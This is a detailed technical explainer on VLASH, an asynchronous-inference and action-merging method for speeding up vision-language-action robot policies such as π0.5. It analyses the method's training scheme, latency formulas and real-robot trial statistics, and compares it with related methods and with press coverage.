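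| Inputs to the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Real image and state (the robot waits) | 97.8% |
| Predicted image and predicted state | 87.6% |
| Predicted image and old state | 68.0% |
| Old image and old state | 45.2% |

Success fell by almost 20 percentage points without an accurate state, so the state was clearly valuable here. But that figure doesn't apply directly to VLASH, which combines a predicted state with an old image and fine-tunes the model to handle the two together. In the third row, the image showed the arm's future position while the state gave an earlier one, and part of the drop may come from that mismatch.

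SR-VLA also checks its predictions at the end of each chunk by comparing the predicted image and state with the real ones. If either differs too much, the system recomputes the affected part of the model's work before the robot moves on. It also recomputes whenever the gripper is about to open or close, and after a set number of chunks without a correction. With these checks, success on the same tasks returned to 97.8%, and the system recomputed at about 32% of the transitions between chunks. The drawback is that the robot pauses again, for an average of 48 ms across LIBERO, compared with 128 ms for a robot that always waits.

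VLASH, as Tang and colleagues describe it, doesn't check whether the robot reached the position it predicted. In the relative case, errors don't build up over many cycles because every cycle starts from a new measurement. But if something blocks the arm just after that measurement, the robot can carry out a whole set of K actions based on a position it never reached. A program could detect this with little computation by comparing the estimate with the measured state at the switch. Correcting it would take another run of the model, and the robot would have to wait or follow a faulty plan in the meantime.

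### Earlier forms of the idea

Control engineers have used predictions to deal with delays since the 1950s. In *Closer Control of Loops with Dead Time* (1957), Otto Smith proposed a method, now called the Smith predictor, for industrial processes in which commands take time to show their effect. The controller acts on the output of a model that simulates the process without the delay. It also compares a delayed copy of that output with the real measurement and uses the difference to correct its next commands. VLASH also uses a prediction but does not make this comparison.

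Researchers who study sequential decisions reached a related result. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, in *Markov Decision Processes with Delays and Asynchronous Cost Collection* (2003), considered a decision-maker that learns the state of its surroundings only after a delay of d steps. It can still decide optimally, given the delay, if it uses the last observed state together with every action taken since:

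$$I_t = (s_{t-d},\ a_{t-d},\ \dots,\ a_{t-1})$$

If the effect of each action is certain, this list determines the present state, and a single predicted state can replace the list. VLASH does this for the robot's body, which moves fairly predictably. This would not work for a person or a rolling ball, because the robot's actions alone don't determine where they go.

*Thinking While Moving* (Xiao and colleagues, 2020) extended work on this problem to robots that choose their next action before finishing the last one. The team trained a neural network to grasp objects by trial and error. Besides the image, the network could receive the part of the previous action that the robot had not yet carried out. The network had to learn where that remaining movement would lead, whereas VLASH calculates the end point and supplies it to the model. Neither version of the VLASH paper cites these three works.

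Tang and colleagues instead compare their method to how people handle reaction delays. People also act on slightly outdated visual information, they write, and use their sense of their own body to anticipate where they will be when the action takes effect. *Is the Cerebellum a Smith Predictor?* (1993), by Miall and colleagues, linked this ability to Smith's design by proposing that the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, makes predictions of this kind. Tang and colleagues use the human comparison only as an analogy and ran no experiments on people. They expected VLAs to be able to compensate in the same way, but found that existing models rely mostly on the image and make little use of the robot's state, so they had to train the models to do it.

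## Training the model to use the predicted position

A VLA can get its arm's position from the camera images or from the robot's state. In ordinary training, both come from the same moment and agree, so the model can learn to rely on either. VLASH makes them disagree, as in the earlier example of a joint at 10° in the image and 15° in the state. A model that learned to rely on the image will still plan from 10° and overshoot.

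Tang and colleagues drew their conclusion that existing models rely mostly on the image from a test in the first version of the paper. They fine-tuned π0.5 on LIBERO once with the robot's state as an input and once without it, then tested both models in simulation with a robot that waits:

| LIBERO task group | With state | Without state |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| Object | 99.6% | 99.6% |
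| Goal | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| LIBERO-10 (longer tasks) | 93.5% | 95.4% |
| Average | 96.8% | 97.7% |

Other teams have also found that the state adds little. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports a gain of at most 1.3 percentage points from adding it. The paper attributes the small gain partly to the model's use of relative movements, which depend less on knowing the current position.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, got nearly the same LIBERO result with π0, which averaged 94.5% without the robot's state (its "proprioceptive states") and 93.8% with it. But they concluded the opposite, that models rely on the state too much. They trained π0 to put a pen into a holder, using demonstrations on a table that was always 80 cm high. With the state as an input, the robot succeeded in all 30 attempts at that height but in none of 60 attempts at 72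 or 90 cm. When the team shifted the height in the state to match the new table, the robot succeeded in all 60. The model had tied its movements to the recorded heights, even though the cameras showed where the pen was.

The LIBERO scores are compatible with both views. A model trained without the state succeeds from images alone, which shows that the state is unnecessary on LIBERO, but a model that receives the state may still use it. The SR-VLA test described earlier suggests that π0.5 uses it, since an outdated state clearly lowered its success.

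The argument for extra training holds under either view, because ordinary training contains no examples in which the image and the state give different positions for the arm, so the model never learns which one to follow. The most direct evidence would be a test of π0.5 with the predicted state but without the extra training, which the first version of the paper doesn't include.

### Shifting the state and the actions together

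Developers almost always fine-tune a large VLA on recordings of the task before they use it. Tang and colleagues keep that stage and change only how they build the training examples. An ordinary example takes the images $o_t$ and the state $s_t$ from the same control step, and the correct answer is the chunk of actions that the demonstrator carried out from that step on:

$$(o_t,\ s_t)\ \rightarrow\ a_t,\ \dots,\ a_{t+H-1}$$

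For VLASH, they draw a random offset δ between 0 and an upper limit, δ_max. They take the state and the actions δ steps later in the same recording but keep the images from step t:

$$(o_t,\ s_{t+\delta})\ \rightarrow\ a_{t+\delta},\ \dots,\ a_{t+\delta+H-1}$$

Suppose a demonstrator moves the joint from 10° to 20° in steps of +2°, +3°, +3° and +2°. The image taken at the start now appears in four different examples:

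| Offset δ | Joint in the image | Joint in the state | Correct movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10° | 10° | +2, +3, +3, +2 |
| 1 | 10° | 12° | +3, +3, +2 |
| 2 | 10° | 15° | +3, +2 |
| 3 | 10° | 18° | +2 |

The image is the same in every row, so the model needs the state to determine whether the joint has 10° left to go or just 2°. A model that ignored the state would learn that all four plans are possible and would produce any one of them. To do better, it has to use the arm's position from the state.

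The method works only if the actions shift along with the state. If the state changed while the correct actions stayed the same, the model would learn to ignore the state. Zhao, Lu and colleagues used this effect to make π0 less dependent on the recorded heights. They added random errors of up to 5 cm to the height in the state and left the actions unchanged. The robot then succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts on the lower table and 11 of 30 on the higher one. Offset training makes the model rely more on the state, so it might make a robot more sensitive to a change such as a higher table. In the first version's robot tests, Tang and colleagues varied the positions of the cubes but mention no change in the table's height.

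Two examples can also have the same state but require different actions. If the demonstrator holds the arm still for ten steps before closing the gripper, the state is identical at offsets 0 and 3, but the gripper should close after ten steps in the first example and after seven in the second. Ordinary training has the same problem with pauses, and offset training doesn't remove it.

The recordings contain the true state at every offset, so training needs neither new demonstrations nor state roll-forward. However, training therefore never exposes the model to roll-forward errors, such as those caused by lagging joints.

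Tang and colleagues draw the offset at random because developers may run the same model on computers of different speeds. The offsets include zero, which also prepares the model for a robot that waits for each new plan before moving. Agouzoul found that increasing the maximum offset, δ_max, improves accuracy at long delays but lowers it at short ones.

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 and SmolVLA for 30,000 steps with 32 examples per step. For SmolVLA on LIBERO, Agouzoul trained only the action expert, for 5,000 steps with 256 examples per step. For the much smaller networks in Kinetix, Agouzoul trained the VLASH version from scratch, which took as much computation as training the original network.

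*TIDAL* (2026) describes a similar way of building training examples, pairing one image with the robot's states 0, 4, 8 and 12 steps later. Its system processes an image once and updates the robot's actions four times from the result, so it reuses images while the robot is running as well as in training. A robot with VLASH uses each set of images for one chunk, and the images are reused only in training.

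Any training-based method requires access to the model's weights and suitable recordings. *FutureRTC* (2026) counts the extra optimisation as a drawback of such methods. It instead gives the VLA an adapter that predicts the images and the state at the time the robot will use the new actions.

### Encoding each image once

The simplest form of offset training treats each combination of image, state and actions as a separate example. This fits into any existing training program, but the model reprocesses the same images for every offset. Because images take up most of the input, Tang and colleagues developed a version that processes them once and shares the result among all the offsets.

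A VLA handles its input as a sequence of tokens, each of which encodes a patch of an image, a piece of text, a state or an action. The shared version puts the observation first and then adds a branch for every offset:

$$\big[\,o_t,\ (s_t, A_t),\ (s_{t+1}, A_{t+1}),\ \dots,\ (s_{t+\delta_{\max}}, A_{t+\delta_{\max}})\,\big]$$

Here $A_{t+\delta}$ is the chunk that starts at step t + δ, and $o_t$ includes the images and the instruction. The model trains on every offset at once instead of one drawn at random.

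The branches must not affect one another. In a transformer, the type of network inside a VLA, tokens exchange information through attention, and a mask sets which tokens each one can use. Tang and colleagues set the mask so that observation tokens can use only each other, while tokens in a branch can use the observation and their own branch. Otherwise, the model could find much of the answer for one offset in the branch next to it, because the chunks overlap. With chunks of 50 actions, those for offsets 0 and 3 share 47 actions.

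A transformer also gives each token a position number. If the numbers continued from one branch to the next, the second branch would start at a position that a state never has when the robot is running, because there is then only one branch. Tang and colleagues therefore number every branch from the end of the observation. With 600 observation tokens numbered 0 to 599 and 50 tokens per branch, every branch has the numbers 600 to 649. This is equivalent to training on separate examples that contain the same images.

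Those are roughly the sizes the revised version gives for π0.5. A single example takes 650 tokens, and five offsets that share an observation take 850, which is 31% more. Five separate examples would take 3,250. The first version gives about 700 tokens for the observation and about 20% for the increase, but going from 750 tokens to 950 is an increase of 27%.

The state has to be in each offset's branch, but π0.5 usually puts it in the common part. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related model from Physical Intelligence that receives the state as text, next to the instruction. Its image tokens can draw on that text, so the result of processing an image depends on the state and differs for each offset. Sharing that result across offsets requires moving the state out of the common part. According to Agouzoul,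 a single pass works when the state has its own route into the model, while SmolVLA, which receives the state among its other input tokens, needs a separate pass for each offset.

### How much training time this saves

Tang and colleagues compared the shared version with ordinary fine-tuning by training π0.5 on LIBERO with four H100 processors. They set δ_max to 3, which gives four offsets. Each processor handled four observations with four offsets each for VLASH and 16 separate examples for ordinary fine-tuning, so both methods trained on 64 examples per step.

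A training step took 129 ms with VLASH and 421 ms without it, a 3.26-fold speedup. Four offsets use 800 tokens when they share an observation and 2,600 when they don't, a nearly identical ratio of 3.25. The close match is partly luck, since the action tokens pass through the smaller action expert and need less computation than the others.

But VLASH needed more steps to reach the same accuracy. The table gives the average success rate on LIBERO, with a robot that waits, and the computing time up to that point, which is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step:

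| Training steps | Ordinary fine-tuning | VLASH |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 94.1% after 70 min | 87.1% after 22 min |
| 20,000 | 97.1% after 140 min | 94.4% after 43 min |
| 30,000 | 96.8% after 210 min | 96.6% after 65 min |

Ordinary fine-tuning took 70 minutes to reach about 94% accuracy and VLASH took 43, so VLASH was about 1.6 times as fast. The gain is larger at higher accuracy. If ordinary fine-tuning improved evenly between 10,000 and 20,000 steps, it would have reached VLASH's final 96.6% after about 129 minutes, twice as long as VLASH took. These figures are rough because Tang and colleagues tested the models only every 10,000 steps and timed only the passes through the network. Their standard recipe also lowers the learning rate gradually over all 30,000 steps, so a run planned with fewer steps might do better than these intermediate scores suggest.

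VLASH probably needs more steps because its examples are less varied. Each step uses 64 examples from only 16 different observations, while ordinary fine-tuning uses 64 different observations per step. The four VLASH examples that share an observation also have nearly the same actions. Even so, VLASH learns more from each observation. It reached 96.6% after 30,000 steps, having processed 480,000 observations, while ordinary fine-tuning had processed 640,000 when it reached 94.1%.

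MIT News reported that the method "accelerated training fivefold", which is more than this test supports. The number may come from the example with five offsets, in which the model trains on five times as many examples per observation, but even by the token counts, that would speed up a step by a factor of only 3.8. The team was more careful with Live Science, stressing that the 3.26-fold speedup applies to a single training step and that total time and cost also depend on the model, hardware, data and number of steps.

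The test also shows that offset training does little or no harm to a robot that waits, since the final scores differ by only 0.2 percentage points. It doesn't show how many steps the model needs before it can use a predicted state well, because the robot always received its current state.

Few robot laboratories have four H100 GPUs available. Tang and colleagues' instructions for their public code combine the shared version with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Their task list includes fine-tuning π0.5 with less than 12 GB of graphics memory, or less than 8 GB if the original weights are compressed.

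### How π0.5 receives the robot's state

Offset training encourages the model to use the state, but the state's input format may make this harder to learn. π0 and SmolVLA convert the state directly into a vector that the network can process, while π0.5 writes it as text and adds it to the instruction.

π0.5 converts the robot's state to text by dividing the range of each component into 256 bins and writing the bin number. A robot arm's state might begin "34, 128, 67, 200". If the bins cover a range of 180°, each is about 0.7° wide, so joint positions of 10° and 15° are about seven bins apart. The rounding therefore loses little information, except when a joint moves so slowly that it stays in the same bin throughout the delay.

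Tang and colleagues object that writing the state as text disrupts its numerical structure. The values 128 and 129 are almost equal, but as text they are different symbols with separate entries in the model's vocabulary. The model therefore has to learn from examples that 129 calls for nearly the same movement as 128. Offset training depends on such small differences, because the states in neighbouring branches are only one control step apart.

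Their remedy is a projection layer like the one in π0, which multiplies the state by a matrix of learned weights:

$$e = W s$$

The result, $e$, is a vector that changes smoothly with the state. Tang and colleagues either insert it where the text of the state would be or add it to the signal that indicates to each layer of the action expert how far the refinement of noise has progressed. The weights in $W$ start at zero, so the layer has no effect at first and fine-tuning begins from the original model's behaviour. For a state padded to 32 numbers and a network 2,048 numbers wide, the layer has about 66,000 weights, in a model with billions.

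Tang and colleagues call the layer optional and say it consistently makes π0.5 move more smoothly, but the first version of their paper gives no measurements of this. Its LIBERO results come from π0.5 without the layer, so VLASH can work with the state as text. However, the team used the layer in all the tests on real robots, so those results don't show how well a real robot would do with VLASH and an unmodified π0.5.

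Independent tests don't support the idea that text is generally a poor format for the robot's state. When Driess and colleagues tested a real robot clearing a table, their model worked well with both text and a projected state, but worse with special tokens created for the state. In *Think Proprioceptively* (2026), tokens from the model's existing vocabulary helped slightly, while projecting the state into the vision-language model's input lowered performance.

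The most controlled comparison of ways to give a model the robot's state is in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned π0.5 without the state and with it supplied in five different ways, then tested each version on 45 simulated kitchen tasks, with 50 attempts per task. Supplying the state as text gave the highest average success rate, 57.7% against 54.6% without the state, and was the only format whose gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. Projecting the state into the vision-language model's input gave 56.8%. The best format depended on the task. Text did best on picking up and placing objects, with 68.7% against 63.2% for this projection, but the projection did best on doors, drawers and similar objects, with 68.8% against 64.3% for text.

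A likely reason text does well is that π0.5 already has a vocabulary for it, while a projection starts untrained. Text takes more computation, because a state of 16 numbers becomes about 66 tokens. None of these comparisons used a state from a later moment than the image, as VLASH does. Text may be good enough when the state mostly repeats what is in the image, yet make it harder for the model to distinguish states a few steps ahead. Testing this would require offset training with both formats on the same tasks.

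Zhao, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model benefits from several successive states, which show how fast the arm is moving. On 20 longer tasks, they fed the state directly to the action expert. Success rose from 28.2% with one state to 39.0% with the last eight, but only to 30.8% when they repeated the current state eight times. So most of the gain came from information about movement, which a single predicted state lacks. VLASH could supply this information by using the pending actions to calculate a series of states up to the switch.

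## Merging small movements into larger ones

Even without pauses, a robot moves only as fast as the people who demonstrated the task, because a model that imitates their recordings also learns their slow pace. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) observed in *DemoSpeedup* that even operators with over 100 hours of practice struggle to move robot arms as fluently as their own hands. Objects and arms block part of their view, they can't feel what the gripper touches, and the equipment adds a delay.

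Tang and colleagues exceed that pace by merging several consecutive actions into one larger action, which the robot carries out in a single control step. They call this action quantization and adopted it from earlier work. Unlike the quantization that compresses a neural network by storing its weights less precisely, it leaves the network and its latency unchanged. The team needed the technique for games such as table tennis, where the robot has to both move and react quickly. Their code lets the operator set how many actions are merged when starting the robot, so the same model can run at normal or double speed.

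### How the merging works

The quantization factor, q, is the number of original actions in each merged action. For relative actions, the program adds them up:

$$\hat{a}_i = a_{iq} + a_{iq+1} + \dots + a_{(i+1)q-1}$$

For absolute actions, the equivalent is to keep the last target of each group and skip the others.

Suppose a joint at 10° has six movements ahead of it that take it to 22°. At 30 Hz, merging them has the following effect:

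| q | Movements | Positions | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, +2, +3, +3, +2, +1 | 11, 13, 16, 19, 21, 22° | 200 ms |
| 1.5 | +2, +4, +4, +2 | 12, 16, 20, 22° | 133 ms |
| 2 | +3, +6, +3 | 13, 19, 22° | 100 ms |
| 3 | +6, +6 | 16, 22° | 67 ms |

When q isn't a whole number, the program can't form whole groups, so it calculates new positions along straight lines between the original ones. With q = 1.5, it needs a position every one and a half steps. The first is 12°, halfway between 11° and 13°, and the second is 16°, the third original position.

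The joint ends at 22° every time, but merging drops the points in between. This hardly matters in free air, but near an obstacle the hand may cut a corner that the demonstrator went around. Small corrections can also disappear. If a person works a part into a slot by moving it +2 mm and then −2 mm, merging the two movements gives zero.

Merging also increases how much movement VLASH has to predict. With a delay of four control steps and q = 2, the robot carries out four merged actions while the model computes, which contain eight original actions. State roll-forward has to include all eight, and training offsets need to reach eight steps because the demonstrations run at the original speed. Without any correction, the arm would be about twice as far from the position the model planned from as it would be without merging, so a method that handles the delay badly should perform worse as q rises.

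### What limits the factor

Latency is one limit on how many actions can be merged, because the merged actions must last until the next chunk is ready. In the first version's robot tests, the execution horizon was 24 actions and the delay was four steps, so q could be as high as 6 without the robot running out of actions. The arm is likely to reach its own limits at a lower q.

Following the same path in 1/q of the time takes q times the speed and q² times the acceleration, so at q = 3 the motors have to accelerate the arm nine times as hard. Kim, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Time Optimal Execution of Action Chunk Policies Beyond Demonstration Speed*, explain why arms then stray from the plan. A typical joint controller applies force in proportion to the joint's distance from its target. With less time for each movement, the joint doesn't get as far, and eventually the required force exceeds what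 the motor can supply. These errors build up while the robot carries out a chunk and make VLASH's estimate of the arm's position at the switch less accurate.

A stiffer controller, which pushes harder for the same distance from the target position, follows fast movements better but also reproduces the jerks in the plan. In *SAIL*, Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) added noise to simulated movements and found that success fell faster with a stiff controller than with a soft one.

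The gripper also has to speed up with the arm, or the arm can start lifting before the fingers have closed. Guo and colleagues found that some gripper controllers couldn't follow the faster commands, so they had to make those controllers stiffer. Kim and colleagues increased the gripper's speed for every accelerated method they compared.

Tasks that require precision tolerate the least merging. In one comparison, Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues added together consecutive hand movements as long as they pointed in similar directions. On Square, a simulated task that needs precise placement, the success rate dropped from 83% at the original speed to 29% with merging, at 1.57 times the speed of the demonstrations. On a stacking task it dropped from 100% to 82%, and the successful attempts took longer than the demonstrations, so larger movements don't always save time. These results are only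 a rough guide to VLASH, because it merges a fixed number of actions and was tested with different models and controllers.

Contact and momentum also limit speed in ways that better tracking can't fix. In the same study, a simulated robot moving at high speed sometimes threw a can out of the workspace. A real robot wiping a whiteboard did worse with the full SAIL system than with simple acceleration, probably because its stiff controller couldn't adapt to continuous contact at the higher speed.

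### Other ways to outpace the demonstrations

The method most similar to action quantization is "Sport Mode", from the robot maker Figure. *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* describes its use on humanoid robots that turn parcels so that a scanner can read their labels. Sport Mode resamples each chunk to make it shorter, then runs it at the usual rate, with no retraining. In Figure's example, a "20% speedup" cuts a chunk to 80% of its length, which makes the robot 1.25 times as fast. If Figure uses the term consistently, the 50% speedup that it found to work well doubles the robot's speed. At that setting, the robots handled parcels faster than the people who had demonstrated the job. At higher settings, throughput fell substantially because movements became too imprecise and the system often needed a reset.

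Figure thinks this works because its model outputs 200 actions per second. At that rate, a hand moving at 20 cm/s covers 1 mm per action, or 2 mm per merged pair. At 30 Hz, the rate in the first version of VLASH, the same hand covers nearly 7 mm per action, or 13 mm per merged pair. A merging factor that is safe for Figure's robots may therefore be too coarse for a robot with a slower control loop.

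Guo and colleagues speed up the training data instead. They first train a model on the original demonstrations and have it predict the movement many times at each recorded moment. If the predictions agree closely, the task probably requires precision at that moment, as in grasping a bottle. The exact path matters less when the predictions vary widely, as when the arm crosses free space. The method removes more of the actions from these less precise stretches, then trains a new model on the shortened demonstrations.

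It also keeps every recorded image. At double speed, the program does this by making two copies of each stretch of actions, one starting with the first action and the other with the second. Without this step, average success on two simulated tasks with the ACT network fell from 56% to 29%.

Their results allow a direct comparison between accelerating a finished model and training a model to be fast. The table averages two simulated tasks, passing a cube between two arms and inserting a part, over two kinds of model:

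| How the robot gets its speed | Success | Control steps per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 43.8% | 364 |
| Chunks thinned out 2× at run time | 39.0% | 198 |
| Training data sped up 2× throughout | 50.5% | 202 |
| Training data sped up 3× throughout | 24.3% | 149 |
| Training data sped up according to precision | 53.5% | 149 |

At double speed, a model trained on faster data did better than the original, while one accelerated only at run time did worse. Guo and colleagues suggest that a faster model makes fewer decisions per task, so fewer errors accumulate, and that larger differences between successive actions are easier to learn. In the last two rows, both models needed equally few steps, but the one accelerated selectively succeeded more than twice as often.

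VLASH merges actions at run time, like the approach in the second row, and uses the same factor throughout the task. But it already requires fine-tuning, so a developer could speed up the recordings at that stage.

DemoSpeedup also worked on a real two-armed robot, the Galaxea R1. With ACT, the robot put a pen in a cup in 24 of 30 attempts, taking 8.3 seconds each. At the original speed, it succeeded in 16 of 30 and took 19.5 seconds. The gain was smaller with Diffusion Policy, a model that refines noise into actions. Guo and colleagues partly attribute this to the pauses while the model computes, which make fast movement jittery. Asynchronous inference addresses those pauses, so the two techniques could complement each other.

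SAIL varies the robot's speed during the task, slowing down when the gripper is about to open or close or when the model predicts a complicated movement. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues also train the model to predict the positions the arm reached in the demonstrations instead of the operator's commands, because the same command leads the arm to a different place at a different speed. When they trained on commands, success on Square fell from 86% to 31%.

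In tests on seven real tasks with ten attempts each, SAIL was set to run at up to five times the demonstrated speed. It ran 1.8 to 3.3 times as fast as the demonstrations and succeeded in 69% of attempts, compared with 49% for a model that was simply sped up. SAIL reached its highest speed when wiping the whiteboard, the only task where it succeeded less often than the sped-up model. On Square, SAIL kept its accuracy largely because it ran only 1.18 times as fast as the demonstrations.

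Kim and colleagues calculate the speed from the robot's physical limits. Their system draws a smooth curve through each chunk and finds the fastest way to follow it without exceeding the speed or torque that the joints can deliver. If no solution exists, the robot returns to its original speed until its next target, when the system tries again. They report that real robots moved up to four times as fast as with the original model, and that throughput doubled for a VLA. Tang and colleagues instead choose q separately for each task. Calculating the speed avoids the need to choose a safe factor in advance, but it takes more engineering because the system needs information about the robot's mechanics.

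### Trials on real robots

The first version of VLASH includes trials of π0.5 on the Galaxea R1 Lite, a robot with two seven-joint arms, and the SO-101, a small arm with six joints. The three tasks were placing a cube in a box, stacking a blue cube on an orange one, and sorting cubes of the two colours into separate boxes. The cubes' starting positions varied. The team made 16 attempts at each task with each method and awarded one point for picking up the object and one for completing the task.

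| Method (first version) | Average score | Speed relative to a robot that waits |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous inference | 83% | 1 (21 s per task) |
| Naive asynchronous inference | 89.7% | – |
| VLASH, q = 1 | 94% | 1.12 (18.8 s per task) |
| VLASH, q = 2 | unchanged | up to 2.03 |
| VLASH, q = 3 | 4.7% lower | up to 2.67 |

The two speeds of VLASH with merging are the best results on any task, whereas 1.12 is an average over all three.

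The revised version repeats the three tasks, with 20 trials per method and up to three attempts per trial, and adds a second model, GR00T N1.6. With merging, the robot did the tasks 1.5 to 2.0 times as fast, "with minimal accuracy loss". According to the revision, VLASH was also more accurate than the other methods at the same speedup. Any of these methods can merge actions, so this is a fairer test than comparing an accelerated VLASH with the others at normal speed. For sorting, MIT News reports an accuracy of 90%, equal to the best other method, at twice the speed.

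MIT News also writes that merging lets a robot complete tasks "two to three times faster". That matches the best speedups in the first version of the paper, 2.03 and 2.67 times, better than the revised range, which has a maximum of 2.0. Live Science gives the revised range for "some tasks". A caption in the MIT article says VLASH folds laundry three times as fast as traditional methods, but in the first version of the paper, folding clothes is a video demonstration, not a scored task.

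### Where the doubled speed comes from

Most of VLASH's speedup comes from merging small movements into larger ones. A robot that waits 103 ms in each 903 ms cycle spends about 2.4 of its 21 seconds per task waiting. VLASH without merging saved nearly that much, 2.2 seconds. At 2.03 times the speed, a 21-second task would take 10.3 seconds, so eliminating the pauses accounts for only about a fifth of the time saved.

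A robot that waits can also merge actions. Assuming that it still uses 24 original actions from each chunk, and that the arm keeps up perfectly, the first version's settings give these speeds:

| q | Movement per cycle | Idle share if the robot waits | Speed if it waits | Speed without pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 ms | 11% | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 400 ms | 20% | 1.80 | 2.26 |
| 3 | 267 ms | 28% | 2.44 | 3.39 |

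Merging alone would make a robot that pauses between movements 1.8 times as fast at q = 2. Asynchronous inference, which removes the pauses, adds a further 26% at q = 2 and 39% at q = 3, because the pauses stay the same length while the movements between them get shorter. Removing the pauses therefore speeds up a fast robot by more than the factor of 1.12 gained without merging.

Even on the best task, the measured speeds were lower than the calculated ones, by about 10% at q = 2 and 21% at q = 3. Real arms lag, grippers take time to close, and a missed grasp adds time at any q, but the trials don't separate these causes.

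The pauses also matter more when the robot takes new images often. On the simulated LIBERO tasks, with K = 5 and no merging, Tang and colleagues calculated that an average π0.5 episode would shrink from 8.4 seconds to 7.2 with a delay of one step, 6.4 with two and 5.7 with three. With a delay of one step, the robot moves for only 33 ms of the 103 ms computation and waits for the rest. Three steps cover nearly all of the computation and give the largest speedup, 1.47 times. A fourth step didn't help further because the robot needed more steps to finish the tasks. For SmolVLA, the speedup reached 1.35 times.

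### How much 16 or 20 trials can tell

The speed results don't need many trials to be credible, because halving the duration of a task is a large effect and the 12% gain in speed without merging matches the gain expected from the length of the pauses.

Accuracy is harder to compare because half of the points are for picking up an object, so the scores don't show how often the robots finished a task. Each method had 16 attempts at each of three tasks, for a total of 48 attempts and 96 possible points. VLASH scored about 90 points, naive asynchronous inference 86 and the waiting robot 80. If every completed attempt also earned the pick-up points, VLASH completed between 42 and 45 attempts and the waiting robot between 32 and 40. VLASH's lead could therefore be as small as two attempts, which could easily be chance, or as large as 13, which would be hard to attribute to luck.

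An experiment would need about 130 attempts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 83% and 94% at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more than 500 per method to confirm a drop from 94% to about 89%, like the one at q = 3. The trials are thus compatible with merging at q = 2 having no effect on accuracy, but also with a loss of several percentage points. VLASH's four-point lead over naive switching in the first version is similarly uncertain.

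With 20 trials, the uncertainty is similar. If 90% accuracy at sorting means 18 successes in 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Allowing three attempts per trial also hides differences between methods. If attempts were independent, a robot that succeeds in 60% of single attempts would succeed in 94% of such trials, and one that succeeds in 80% would reach 99%. A clumsier method could therefore have nearly the same success rate, with its failed attempts showing up mainly as longer completion times.

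The revised version reports results for GR00T N1.6 only at q = 1, where no movements are merged. These trials can show whether VLASH works without pauses on a second VLA, but the evidence that merging increases speed comes only from π0.5. The suitable merging factor may differ between models because it depends on how far apart a model's actions are and how fast its demonstrators moved.

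## How quickly the robot reacts

Tang and colleagues measure how quickly a robot reacts by its maximum reaction latency, the longest possible time between a change in the surroundings and the first action that takes it into account. A robot that finishes its task in half the time doesn't necessarily react sooner. The delay is longest when a change happens just after the cameras have taken their images, because the model can't respond to the change until it receives the next set.

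### The longest possible wait

Let D be the time the robot takes to carry out K actions from a chunk. Suppose a ball changes direction just after a waiting robot has taken its images. The model spends L computing a chunk from those images, and the robot spends D carrying it out. The robot then takes new images, which show where the ball is now going, and the model needs another L to compute a response:

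$$T_{\text{sync}} = L + D + L = D + 2L$$

An asynchronous robot doesn't have to finish its movements first. It can take new images as soon as the model has finished the previous computation, which is at most L after the ball changed direction. The response is ready after another L:

$$T_{\text{async}} = 2L$$

The revised version of the VLASH paper uses these two formulas. Their ratio shows how much asynchronous inference cuts the maximum reaction latency:

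$$\frac{D+2L}{2L} = 1 + \frac{D}{2L}$$

The table applies the formulas to π0.5 with a single input image. The robot carries out 25 actions at 50 Hz, so D is 500 ms.

| Processor | L | Robot that waits | Asynchronous, same L | Ratio | Asynchronous with RTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 23.2 ms | 546 ms | 46 ms | 11.8 | 79–97 ms |
| RTX 5090 | 30.4 ms | 561 ms | 61 ms | 9.2 | 103–128 ms |
| RTX 4090 | 36.1 ms | 572 ms | 72 ms | 7.9 | 123–152 ms |

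RTC reacts later because of its extra computation, which makes its latency 1.7 to 2.1 times as long in the revised version. The last column applies that range to each processor.

Tang and colleagues calculated the reaction latencies with formulas, using the time they measured for the model to run on each processor. The formulas leave out the time that cameras need to deliver an image and that motors need to get an arm moving, so a real arm responds later than the table suggests. These extra delays affect both kinds of robot, which makes the true ratio between their latencies smaller.

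The formulas also give the same ratio for any other asynchronous method with the same L, including naive switching and training-time RTC, because VLASH's state roll-forward changes the model's input but not its computation time. When Agouzoul timed SmolVLA on an RTX 3090, a chunk took 403 ms with training-time RTC and 405 ms with naive switching.

The original RTC is the exception, but how much latency it adds depends on the model. It added only 15.9% to SmolVLA's latency in the same test. For π0.5, *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports an increase of 79%, within the range that Tang and colleagues found. In that paper's measurements, π0.5 spent 55% of its time processing the images and the instruction before refinement began. Tripling the other 45%, as Agouzoul's estimate of RTC's extra computation implies, would make the whole run 1.9 times as long, close to the measured 1.79. Black, Galliker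 and Levine's own measurements for π0.5 amount to an increase of 28%, but they used half the usual number of refinement rounds.

The maximum reaction latency also does not measure how good the response is. At 50 Hz, A2C2, which corrects each action separately, could produce its first adjusted action within about 25 ms of a change. By this measure it would beat every method in the table, even though it can only adjust the existing plan.

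### What the ratio compares

Unlike the asynchronous robot in the table, the waiting robot pauses. It also takes new images much less often. On the RTX 5090, it takes one every 530 ms, while the asynchronous robot takes one every 30 ms.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, distinguish two ways of scheduling an asynchronous robot. With lazy execution, the model starts only when the current actions are about to run out, so that the new chunk arrives just in time. With continuous execution, it starts again as soon as it has finished. The formula 2L holds only for continuous execution. A lazy robot takes new images once every K actions, so its worst case is

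$$T_{\text{lazy}} = D + L$$

On the RTX 5090 this is 530 ms, only 5% less than the 561 ms for a robot that waits, so nearly all of the ninefold reduction comes from running the model more often.

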